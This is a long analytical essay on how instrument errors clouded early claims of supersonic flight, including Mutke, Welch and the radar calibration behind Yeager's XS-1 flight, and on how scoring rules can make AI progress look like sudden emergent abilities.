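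The Allies captured and studied the German test records, and historians have found no trace of the flight in them. Dittmar's official best was 1,004.5 km/h (624 mph), in level flight in October 1941, and he claimed only to have been the first to knock on the sound barrier. The missing record counts against Ziegler's story, since a test flight at record speed should have left paperwork. But neither the missing record nor a limit measured on a Spitfire or an Me 262 can show that the Me 163 was incapable of Mach 1. The claim is unproved, and there is little reason to believe it.

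### Mutke's Me 262

Hans Guido Mutke was training on the Messerschmitt Me 262, a twin-engined jet fighter, when he made his dive on 9 April 1945. *Dr. Hans Guido Mutke and the Dive of his Me-262* (Campbell and Harsch, 2019) gives his account. He was at about 39,000 feet when he heard that an American P-51 was closing on a comrade. He dived at 40 degrees under full power, and the aircraft began to shake and swing from side to side. The airspeed needle stuck at its stop, 1,100 km/h (684 mph), and he lost control.

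Mutke then changed the angle of the whole tailplane, which the pilot could adjust on the Me 262. The shaking suddenly stopped and he had control for a few seconds. He throttled back, both engines went out, and the shaking returned. After he landed, he found that the aircraft had lost many rivets and its wings were distorted.

The needle is poor evidence for either side. If the dial was calibrated for sea level, like the American ones, a correct reading of 1,100 km/h at 30,000 feet would mean almost Mach 1.5, far more than anyone has suggested. If it corrected for height to show true speed, the same reading would mean about Mach 1.01, and the dial would have had to read 17% too high for an Me 262 at Mach 0.86 to push the needle to the stop. Yoon (2004), in *Me 262 & the Sound Barrier*, attributes the reading to shock waves around the pressure probe. This explanation may be right, but he gives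 neither the direction nor the size of the error for an Me 262.

Mutke's best evidence is that control came back while he was still going very fast. Buffeting is worst just below Mach 1 and tends to stop above it, and later pilots described the same sequence in aircraft that certainly went supersonic. Yoon replies that everything Mutke noticed can happen well below Mach 1, including the vibration, the pitching down, the useless elevator and the faulty airspeed reading. He does not discuss the few seconds of smooth flight.

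There are subsonic explanations for that too. According to Smithsonian magazine, NACA test pilot George Cooper watched the shock wave on the wing of his instrumented P-51 move back as he dived faster and forward as he increased the wing's lift. At a particular combination of speed and lift, it flickered back and forth and the controls buffeted. Changing the tailplane angle changes the wing's lift, so Mutke could have moved out of the buffeting and back into it without reaching Mach 1. Blackburn also pointed out that a diving aircraft enters warmer air, where the same speed is a lower Mach number and the shock waves tend to disappear.

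Mutke's memory is another difficulty. According to Campbell and Harsch, he did not become convinced that he had gone supersonic until 1989, after talking to experts at a conference in Munich. Victor Harsch interviewed him between 1989 and 2000, when Mutke already knew what a supersonic flight was supposed to feel like.

Mutke's supporters also cite an American pilot's handbook for the Me 262 from 1946, the year before Yeager's flight. The handbook says that the controls stop working at 590 to 620 mph, but that above the speed of sound "this condition disappears and normal control is restored". This is surprising knowledge for 1946, and someone may have learned it in flight. But the handbook names no pilot and gives no measurement. It also says that the fastest reported dives were shallow and reached 590 mph, which is only Mach 0.87 at 30,000 feet. The claim about control returning could repeat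 a German pilot's impression, which would give it the same weakness as Mutke's own story.

In 1999 Otto Wagner of the Technical University of Munich calculated that the Me 262 could in theory exceed Mach 1, but he lacked accurate figures for its drag, the main obstacle. Wagner said he could not rule out a supersonic flight but could imagine that Mutke had stayed just below Mach 1.

The German and British tests are evidence against Mutke's claim. Messerschmitt's pilots found that the Me 262 went out of control at Mach 0.86, with the nose dropping too strongly for the control column to correct. The RAE put the highest safe speed at Mach 0.84. Yoon concludes that Mutke would not have survived flying faster than sound, and estimates that he reached about Mach 0.85.

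This goes beyond what the tests showed. Neither team flew faster than Mach 0.86, and a limit set by the control column does not necessarily apply to a pilot who moves the whole tailplane, as Yeager later did in the XS-1. The tests make a supersonic dive and recovery unlikely but do not rule it out. The aviation writer Dan Hampton told Campbell and Harsch that it was "possible, though not probable", and that no documentation existed. The lack of documentation is a stronger objection than the test results.

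### Welch's XP-86

George Welch, North American Aviation's test pilot, is said to have passed Mach 1 in a dive in October 1947, before Yeager did. Richard Hallion, a former Air Force historian, found no sign that Welch ever claimed this in public. The story spread through Blackburn's book *Aces Wild*, but Blackburn didn't join North American until 1954. He wrote that Welch had certainly flown the XP-86 supersonic before 13 November 1947, and left readers to decide whether Welch had done so before Yeager's flight on 14 October.

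The landing gear provides good evidence, independent of airspeed, against the claim that Welch went supersonic on the first XP-86 flight, on 1 October. According to North American's own report, quoted by the British writer Duncan Curtis and summarised in Smithsonian magazine, Welch had trouble raising the gear immediately after take-off and later had trouble lowering the nose wheel. Curtis concluded that Welch had no opportunity for a high-speed dive. The company kept the gear locked down on the next few flights, which created too much drag for Mach 1, and Welch did not fly with it raised until after Yeager's flight. If Curtis is right about the sequence, Welch also could not have gone supersonic half an hour before Yeager, as another version of the story claims.

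The later dates are harder to settle. Ed Horkey, an aerodynamicist at North American, said in 1994 that Welch had reached Mach 1.02 on 19 October, and that NACA tracking equipment had measured the speed. But the magazine's writer found a report in the National Archives indicating that the NACA did not begin collecting data on the XP-86 until January 1948. Horkey may have misremembered the date, or who did the tracking.

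The same report covers eight calibration flights between 19 January and 13 February 1948. The highest Mach number "obtained to date" in a descent from 35,000 to 40,000 feet was 0.937 after correction. If "to date" covers the whole XP-86 programme, Welch had not gone supersonic in 1947. If it covers only the eight flights, the figure is not evidence about his earlier dives. The report also describes the correction as negative, which suggests that the raw readings were too high. An error in that direction would support a sceptic's case, because it could make a subsonic dive look supersonic. The NACA found the opposite error near Mach 1 on the XS-1 and XF-88.

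Another archive document points the other way. North American left data above Mach 0.919 out of its final set of flight reports so the reports could have a lower security classification, and promised to put that data in a secret appendix. The magazine's writer takes this and other wording as a hint that Welch passed Mach 1 on 19 November 1947 and again two days later. The appendix is missing, and an Air Force archivist found no flight reports in the collection that supposedly received the company's records. The hint is weak because the cutoff would have excluded data from a flight at Mach 0.95 as well as one at Mach 1.02.

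Engineers and pilots also disagree about whether the XP-86 could reach Mach 1. Robert Kempel, a retired NASA flight-test engineer, calculated that at Mach 0.929 the aircraft had overcome only about 18% of the peak rise in drag near Mach 1. He doubted that its original J35 engine could take it through the rest, and so did Bob Hoover, who flew alongside on the first flight. But Roland Beamont, a British test pilot, dived a J35-powered XP-86 in May 1948 and reported that the Machmeter showed 1.0 or slightly more at 29,000 feet. His reading may have been too high because of the same error that the NACA had corrected three months earlier. For Kempel's argument to hold, though, instrument error would have to explain the whole difference between Beamont's reading and the speed at which drag should have stopped him.

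The Air Force's official date for the XP-86's first supersonic flight is 26 April 1948. The records of that flight are missing too, including which engine the aircraft had, so no surviving data support the official date. A supersonic flight in November 1947 remains possible, but it would not change who was first.

### Sound and unsound dismissals

A sceptic can reject a claim for a bad reason. In February 1939, British experts doubted an American report that a Curtiss fighter had dived at 575 mph, according to the newspaper item *Diving Speed of Plane*. They believed that a wave of air stopped any diving aircraft at about 550 mph. Harry Wimperis, a former director of scientific research at the Air Ministry, had said that aeroplanes were never likely to exceed 600 mph.

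The supposed limit was wrong. In *Observations of Compressibility Phenomena in Flight*, Rhode and Pearson reported instrumented dives in which an American naval fighter reached 550 mph at only Mach 0.74, and Tobin's Spitfire later reached 606 mph. The Curtiss figure may still have been too high, but the experts had not shown that it was, because their limit came from a theory about what aircraft could do. Fisher and Hoover, by contrast, had flown the type in question as fast as it would go.

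Engineers can also be too quick to blame the gauge. In December 1948 the Soviet pilot Ivan Fedorov dived a Lavochkin La-176 jet fighter from 29,700 feet to 19,700, and his colleagues at first thought the airspeed indicator had malfunctioned. This Day in Aviation's *26 December 1948* says he repeated the dive early in January and reached Mach 1.02 six times.

Six similar readings make a random malfunction unlikely, but they don't rule out a position error, which would recur on every dive. If the La-176's static holes behaved like those on the XS-1's booms, Fedorov was flying faster than the gauge showed, but if they behaved like those on the XP-86, he may not have reached Mach 1. Deciding between the two would require calibrating the La-176's own installation at that speed.

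## How the XS-1's supersonic flight was verified

The evidence for the first supersonic flight that historians accept also depended on pressure instruments that misread near Mach 1. On 14 October 1947, US Air Force test pilot Chuck Yeager reached Mach 1.06 in the Bell XS-1 over Muroc airfield in California. His Machmeter never showed that number, which engineers calculated after he landed.

The engineers and the pilot worked for different organisations. Young (1997), in *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*, describes an agreement under which the Air Force ran the flights, while the NACA looked after the instruments and received the data first. The NACA preferred a slower, more systematic programme to the Air Force's hurried one. It had a stake in the result, since it had helped to design the XS-1 and would share the credit, but it was further removed from the claim than Republic had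 been when it calculated the speed of its own P-47.

### The readings of autumn 1947

Yeager approached Mach 1 in small steps. After several flights the NACA produced a corrected Mach number to set beside the one he had read in the cockpit:

| Flight | Indicated Mach number | Corrected Mach number | Static-pressure error implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 0.865 | 0.89 | 4% |
| 3 October | 0.88 | 0.92 | 6% |
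| 8 October | 0.925 | 0.945 | 3% |
| 10 October, first analysis | 0.94 | 0.957 | 2% |
| 10 October, second analysis | 0.94 | 0.997 | 8% |
| 14 October | 0.98, then off the scale | 1.06 | – |

The last column shows the position error, as a share of the impact pressure, that would account for the whole correction. The Machmeter read low in every case.

The variation in the size of the correction is harder to explain. When the NACA later calibrated the nose boom, which supplied the pilot's instruments, it found an error of about 6% at lower speeds and 15% near Mach 1.07. The correction for 3 October and the second one for 10 October are consistent with that calibration, but the others are too small. Careless reading of the dial does not fully explain this, because a mistake of 0.005 would change the implied error by less than one percentage point. The engineers were probably still working out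 the correction while the flights went on.

The flight of 10 October shows how much the estimated speed depended on the correction applied to the cockpit reading. At an indicated Mach 0.94, Yeager pulled back on the control column and almost nothing happened. The first analysis put his speed at Mach 0.957. NACA staff worked through the weekend and raised the figure to 0.997, more than tripling the correction to the same cockpit reading. Many people on both teams believed that he had already passed Mach 1.

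Before the next flight, the NACA engineers told Yeager not to exceed an indicated Mach 0.96 unless he was certain it was safe. If the static-pressure error was still 8%, an indicated 0.96 meant about Mach 1.02, so he could have gone supersonic without exceeding their limit.

### How radar calibrates a pressure instrument

Nothing in the cockpit could show whether 0.957 or 0.997 was right. Gracey's *Measurement of Static Pressure on Aircraft* (1957) states that only an in-flight calibration can determine an installation's actual errors. One method was to fly low past a landmark where people on the ground could measure the air pressure accurately. Brunn and Stillwell's *Mach Number Measurements and Calibrations During Flight at High Speeds* (1956) calls this impractical for rocket aircraft and describes how the NACA used radar instead.

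The first step is to find out how pressure varies with height on the day of the flight. A balloon carries up a radiosonde, a small package that measures temperature and pressure and sends the values to the ground by radio. Engineers divide the atmosphere into layers between successive readings and calculate the thickness of each:

Δh = (RT/g) ln(p₁/p₂)

Here T is the average absolute temperature of the layer, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top, R is the gas constant for air, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the layer thicknesses gives the height at which each pressure occurs.

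Meanwhile a ground radar tracks the aircraft. It measures the distance to the aircraft and the angle of the antenna above the horizon, and a camera on the antenna photographs the aircraft so that engineers can correct the angle. The height is the distance multiplied by the sine of the angle, with small corrections for the curve of the earth and the bending of light. The engineers then look up the true static pressure at that height and compare it with the pressure that the aircraft recorded at the same moment. The difference is the position error. (The two records have to match in time, so in the XF-88 dives Goodman had the aircraft's recorder send its timing signal to the ground by radio.)

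Suppose an aircraft's recorders show a total pressure of 689 pounds per square foot and a static pressure of 367, which give a Mach number of 0.99. Radar puts the aircraft at 43,000 feet, where the balloon survey gives a true static pressure of 339. The measured static pressure was therefore 28 pounds per square foot too high, an error of 8% of the true impact pressure of 350. With the correct static pressure, the Mach number is 1.06.

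The corrected result replaces the aircraft's own static pressure reading with the true pressure at its height. The engineers then need only the total pressure from the aircraft, which a forward-facing tube measures well near Mach 1. They can therefore use a flight with a good radar track both to measure the aircraft's speed and to calibrate its instruments. They can also apply the resulting error curve to later flights, provided that each reading corresponds to only one speed.

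### Accuracy near Mach 1

By the 1950s the radar could measure distance to within about 60 feet and the antenna's angle to within about 0.03 degrees. Brunn and Stillwell estimated that the resulting error in height was at most about 100 feet. In the example above, an error of that size would change the Mach number by only about 0.004.

The balloon survey could cause more error. Early surveys used radar to find the balloon's height, so any error in the radiosonde's pressure reading carried directly into the calibration. The radiosonde's probable error was about 3 millibars, enough to shift a Mach number of 1.06 at 43,000 feet by about 0.015. Some calibrations by this method showed large discrepancies. Calculating the height layer by layer was considerably more accurate, but the NACA may still have been using the older radar method in 1947.

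Even with the improved method, Brunn and Stillwell expected errors of up to 2% in the calibrations and thought an overall accuracy of 1% would be hard to achieve. Goodman's estimate for the XF-88, made closer to the date of Yeager's flight, was 2% of the impact pressure. At 37,000 feet, Goodman allowed a larger error for the aircraft's own measurement of pressure altitude (0.07 inches of mercury) than for the radar measurement (0.046).

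An error of 2% in either form comes to about 0.02 in Mach number. The corrected figure for 10 October was Mach 0.997, so the true speed could have been on either side of Mach 1, and those who thought Yeager had already gone supersonic may have been right. The corrected figure for 14 October, Mach 1.06, exceeds Mach 1 by about three times the likely error. If the engineers had repeated their first mistake of 10 October, their calculated speed would have been too low.

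### What the engineers had by 14 October

The radar method was older than the XS-1's powered flights. Goodman took it from Zalovcik and Wood's *Static-pressure error of airspeed installation*, a NACA report issued in February 1946. The radio transcript that Young reproduces shows that a NACA radar station was operating on 14 October. The station contacted the B-29 bomber carrying the XS-1 and cleared it to release the rocket plane. The equipment and the method were therefore available, but this does not prove that the radar kept a usable track throughout the flight.

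The XS-1's own error curve was much less complete. Bell's pilot had made an airspeed calibration flight in May 1947, but only to Mach 0.72. The NACA's corrections show that its engineers had some way of extending the curve that autumn, but the revision of 10 October suggests that the curve was still provisional near Mach 1. They can't have had an established supersonic curve for the XS-1 before it had flown at supersonic speed.

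Much of the missing work was done later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Supersonic Research Airplane XS-1* (1948), a report for aircraft manufacturers dated 9 January, listed airspeed calibration among its subjects. The NACA added the instrument that compared the pressures at the two booms only after that date, and presented curves for both booms in May 1948.

The figure of 1.06 probably came either from the pressures recorded on 14 October combined with the radar track, or from a provisional correction based on earlier tracks. Both methods would have been reasonable, but the second was weaker because it required extending a curve into the region where shock waves change the error most.

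Zalovcik (1949), in *A Radar Method of Calibrating Airspeed Installations on Airplanes in Maneuvers*, also warned that if strong shocks pass over the static holes, it may be impossible to obtain a calibration that gives a single Mach number for each reading. On the XS-1's nose boom, a reading of about 0.94 could mean a speed just below Mach 1 or one close to Mach 1.07. No error curve, however accurate, can distinguish the two, but a radar track of the flight can.

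### Why the needle left the scale

In his pilot's report, which Young dates to 28 October, Yeager wrote that the Machmeter needle fluctuated briefly at 0.98 and then went off the scale. He estimated Mach 1.05 by assuming the scale would have continued evenly beyond its last mark. During the flight he told Captain Jackie Ridley, the project engineer, that the Machmeter had "gone screwy". In a later recollection, quoted in the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *sound barrier the flight*, he gave the last reading as 0.965.

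Yeager's assumption made up for the missing part of the scale but did not correct the position error. His estimate may have come close to Mach 1.06 because that error had almost disappeared by then, once the fuselage's bow wave had moved back past the static holes on the nose boom.

That wave probably also made the needle jump as it passed, though this is an inference, since Yeager saw only the needle. The later calibration showed the wave passing near Mach 1.07, which agrees with a top speed of Mach 1.06 within measurement error. If the needle had simply risen past the end of the scale while the static pressure was still 6% too high, an indicated Mach 1.05 would have meant about Mach 1.10.

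The reading of 0.98 fits the 1948 curve less well. On that curve, the growing error should have held the needle at about 0.94 or 0.95 until the wave passed. Yeager may have noticed the needle when it had already begun to jump, or the error may have been smaller that day than in the later tests. With an error of 8%, for example, a reading of 0.98 would correspond to about Mach 1.04. The surviving readings do not show which explanation is right, but the corrected speed does not depend on this.

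### Checks on the pressure head and the booms

Engineers had other evidence besides the radar, but some of it used the same static pressure as the Machmeter and could share its error:

| Evidence | Does it use static pressure measured on the XS-1? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the pressure head | Yes | Tests the tube, not its position on the aircraft |
| Comparing the two booms | Yes | Shows that they differ, not which is right |
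| Drop test of the new head | No | Not accurate enough to correct the XS-1's readings |
| Radar and balloon survey | No | Errors in height or in the atmospheric pressure |
| Return of elevator control | No | Does not give a precise speed |
| Sonic boom | No | Needs a reliable witness |
| Flights by other pilots | Yes, for their speeds | The same position error can recur |

The original Kollsman pressure head had a bulge behind its static holes. Replacing it with a head that had no bulge hardly changed the wing boom's error curve, so the NACA attributed the sudden jump to the aircraft.

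A separate test of the Kollsman head explains why the change made so little difference. The engineers mounted the head in the fast-moving air above another aircraft's wing, where the bulge raised the static pressure by only about 1% of the impact pressure. This error disappeared between Mach 0.98 and 1.0. On the XS-1, the air at the head never passed smoothly through that range, because its speed jumped when the bow wave went by. The much larger pressure change from this jump would have hidden any effect of the bulge.

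These tests made the correction easier to trust because they identified the error being corrected. They could not show how fast Yeager had flown, because even a perfectly made head would have given the wrong speed if the aircraft had raised the pressure around it.

The comparison between the booms had a similar limit. The engineers worked out the nose boom's error from the wing boom's radar calibration, so the comparison did not provide a second, independent calibration.

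The readings from the two booms jumped at different speeds, as they should if separate bow waves were moving back past them. A faulty gauge could produce one jump, but it would be unlikely to produce both at the speeds an engineer would expect from the shapes of the wing and fuselage.

### Elevator control and the sonic boom

Yeager also noticed a change that did not depend on any pressure gauge. On 10 October he had lost the use of the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. According to the radio transcript, he reported on 14 October that its effectiveness had returned, then complained about the Machmeter. Young places the recovery at an indicated Mach 0.96, which would have been about Mach 1.02 with the same 8% error as before.

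Hubert Drake of the NACA later measured the loss of elevator control on the second XS-1, which had a thicker wing and tail. The elevator was only about an eighth as effective at Mach 0.99 as at Mach 0.30, and it regained effectiveness above that speed. An elevator that recovers while the aircraft is still accelerating therefore suggests that the aircraft has passed about Mach 0.99.

Yeager's loss of control on 10 October is consistent with both Mach 0.957 and Mach 0.997, so it cannot show which analysis was right. Drake found that above about Mach 0.93 the pilot could already move the elevator through a wide range without feeling much effect.

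Mutke also reported regaining control, but only after moving the whole tailplane of his Me 262. Yeager had a movable tailplane too and had tested it during the climb, but according to Young, he apparently did not use it again after reaching an indicated Mach 0.92. NACA measurements later showed that the elevator on an XS-1 lost its effect near Mach 1 and regained it above that speed. No one made such measurements on an Me 262.

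The elevator evidence depends partly on the airspeed system, because Drake needed corrected pressure readings to determine the Mach number at which control returned. A calibration error would have shifted his figures, but it could not have created the loss and recovery that Yeager felt through the controls. The recovery also came where the corrected readings indicated it should.

At a conference in January 1948, Yeager also described a sharp jolt at about Mach 0.98 as the aircraft slowed down. Drake found that the elevator regained its effect at about Mach 0.97 to 0.96 during deceleration, and that the nose moved suddenly if the pilot was not holding the elevator at the right angle. The jolt came every time the XS-1 slowed from above Mach 0.97, so a pilot who felt it could tell that he had been close to the speed of sound, but not that he had exceeded it.

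The sonic boom is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Young writes of a "sharp double crack" over the desert but gives no witness's record of when and where it was heard. Ziegler's story about the Me 163 lacks the same kind of record, and the omission matters just as much here.

Also, a boom from Mach 1.06 probably would not have reached the ground. Yeager's 700 mph was supersonic in the cold air at 43,000 feet, but the speed of sound near the ground is about 760 mph. In still air, the shock wave from an aircraft in level flight at 700 mph bends upwards in the warmer air below and turns back before reaching the ground. Wind can alter this, so the reports may be true. But silence on the ground would not have been evidence against supersonic flight, and a boom without a recorded time adds little to the radar evidence.

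### Repetition by other pilots

By May 1948 four more pilots had exceeded Mach 1 in the XS-1s: Herbert Hoover and Howard Lilly of the NACA, and James Fitzgerald and G. E. Lundquist of the Air Force. Each of the two aircraft had made 15 flights since the January conference. Because the rocket engine ran for only about two minutes at full thrust, the aircraft had spent a total of just 16 minutes above Mach 1, 13 of them in the thin-winged aircraft Yeager had flown.

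Repeating the flight made random instrument failure an unlikely explanation for Yeager's readings. It did less to rule out position error, which could recur on every flight in the same aircraft. Fedorov's six similar readings in the La-176 did not settle his claim for the same reason. Flights in the second XS-1 helped somewhat because its wing was thicker, but the two aircraft were otherwise very similar.

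Later, faster flights gave stronger evidence that an XS-1 could exceed Mach 1. The NACA's calibration of the nose boom extended to Mach 1.17, where an error of 0.02 would still leave the aircraft above Mach 1. These flights would have shown that the aircraft could fly supersonically even if the engineers had misjudged the flight of 14 October, though not that Yeager had done it on that date.

Engineers from other companies could also examine the method. People from Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed, North American and Republic were in the audience for the NACA papers in May 1948. The papers showed the error curves, explained the jumps and gave the estimated accuracy. Republic had published none of this with its 725 mph figure. The Air Force and the NACA officially confirmed the supersonic flight on 15 June.

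The claim that the XS-1 flew supersonically on 14 October thus came to depend on an instrument reading corrected with a response curve that the engineers had measured, much of it after the flight. Evidence with different sources of error also supported the claim. A bad balloon survey could have given Yeager the wrong speed, but it could not have restored his elevator control at an indicated Mach 0.96.

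## Scoring rules that make AI progress look sudden

Some scoring rules make steady improvement in AI look like a sudden jump. An evaluator who chooses a scoring rule sets part of the test's response curve, and can work out the effect with arithmetic. The NACA, by contrast, had to measure the XS-1's response curve in flight.

### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^10. A partial-credit rule would instead count the steps the model got right.

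| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 gains three steps, but its all-or-nothing score rises by only 11 percentage points. From 0.80 to 0.99, it gains fewer than two steps, while the score rises by almost 80 points. Anyone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

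A small test makes early progress even harder to see. At a per-step accuracy of 0.50, the model completes about one task in a thousand, so it scores zero on a 100-task test about nine times in ten. At 0.60 it completes six in a thousand and still scores zero more often than not. Telling these two accuracies apart takes more than 50 times as many tasks with all-or-nothing scoring as with counting correct steps. For telling 0.95 from 0.99, the two rules work about equally well.

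A pass mark can have the same effect without a chain of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with model size but the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a fixed level. The recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at a single size. A multiple-choice question works similarly, because the model gets no credit until it ranks the right answer above every wrong one.

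### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reanalysis

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extending the trend from smaller models would therefore not predict it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

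The claim worried safety researchers because a developer who cannot predict an ability from smaller models may train a dangerous one without warning.

Wei and colleagues warned that giving credit only for an exact match could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks they also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because they had also seen them on multiple-choice tasks, where the model does not have to get a long answer exactly right.

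Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the scoring explanation (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023). They asked four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the larger sizes. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens (digits or pieces of words) that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

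They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact-match scoring. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the p^10 calculation predicts. The evidence is strong for these two tasks because the researchers changed the scoring rule while keeping the models' answers the same.

Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, is less conclusive. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps, and over 92% of the hand-labelled cases came from exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. That percentage is harder to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules.

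The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps can also miss them. It divides the total change in score by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula gives 8.5, which is below the cutoff for a jump, even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the one before it.

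Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced all the jumps others had reported. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility of real emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, published a less cautious article suggesting that the result could perhaps end worries about such abilities.

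### Jumps that remain under other metrics

For multiple-choice tasks, the 2023 reanalysis replaced right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this metric.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75, although it has learned no more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues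 suspected that only the largest LaMDA model had beaten chance on the tasks in question, although they had to guess how the 2023 paper had scaled its scores.

Du and colleagues also trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. They compared the results with each model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting the next token of its training text. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these were exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and two were sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. For the exams, they also tracked the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, and found that real improvement began at the same loss.

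Right-or-wrong marking therefore did not create the flat stretch on the exams. It may still explain the one on the word problems, for which Du and colleagues reported only exact-match scores. Exam scores began to improve once the loss fell below 2.2, but they rose gradually rather than jumping to a high level. The 2.2 figure applies only to models trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

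Part of the delay on MMLU may come from the exam's format. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), MMLU scores jump when a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form. A model could know a good deal of history before it learned to match an answer to a letter. The jump would then reflect a real improvement in taking exams rather than in knowing history.

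Zhao and colleagues also found that luck affects the model size at which a jump appears. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying the random starting point, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a jump wherever a successful model happened to follow a smaller one that failed. With other starting points, the jump would appear at a different size or not at all.

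The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss. Each model therefore either learned the skill or did not, while the probability of learning it changed smoothly. If large models behave the same way, a developer could at best forecast the chance that the next model will have a given skill.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions. At the same point, some of its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model draws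 on, began to pick out the relevant number.

The team then copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the leap, and this recovered most of the improvement. This is better evidence that the patterns caused the leap than the timing alone. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once.

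The largest Pythia model in the experiment had 410 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. The leaps also occurred on a single question while one model was being trained, whereas Wei and colleagues had compared finished models of different sizes on whole tests. If a model learns many small skills at different times, its average score on a large test can rise smoothly even though it learns each skill suddenly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that researchers still cannot say which ones reflect a real change inside the model.

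A continuous metric does not necessarily make progress predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer closely tracked the amount of computation used in training for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% once the researchers divided the probability by the total for all the available options. A larger model may raise the probability of the right answer but raise that of a wrong answer even more. Converting the result to a Brier score did not restore the close relationship with computation.

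### Whether the whole task has become possible

A model whose underlying ability rose smoothly may still have become able to do a job it could not do before, and an all-or-nothing score can be the right measure of that change. Getting nine steps out of ten right does not produce a working program if the remaining mistake stops it from running. If a capability threshold concerns a dangerous procedure in which every step has to work, the developer needs to know how often the model completes the procedure. The rise from 11% to 90% in the table would then be a large practical change, even though it took only a modest gain in accuracy per step. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a metric implies about mastery of the task.

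Partial credit can make this kind of progress look too small. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the p^10 calculation around to find the longest task that a model can complete at a given success rate, s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets 90% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99%, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score per step but lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

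The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models do not behave so simply. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was getting fewer than half the totals right within 15 steps. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

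Part of the decline occurred because models became more likely to make mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. On other tasks, a model may notice and fix a mistake, in which case the formula would underestimate its chance of finishing.

Steps can also differ in difficulty. A model that always gets nine routine steps right and always fails the tenth would earn 90% under partial credit. The p^10 rule would predict that it finishes 35% of the time, but it would never finish. An evaluator therefore has to test the whole task to find out whether the model can do it. Recording the result of each step as well can give some warning before the first success and identify the step that the model fails.

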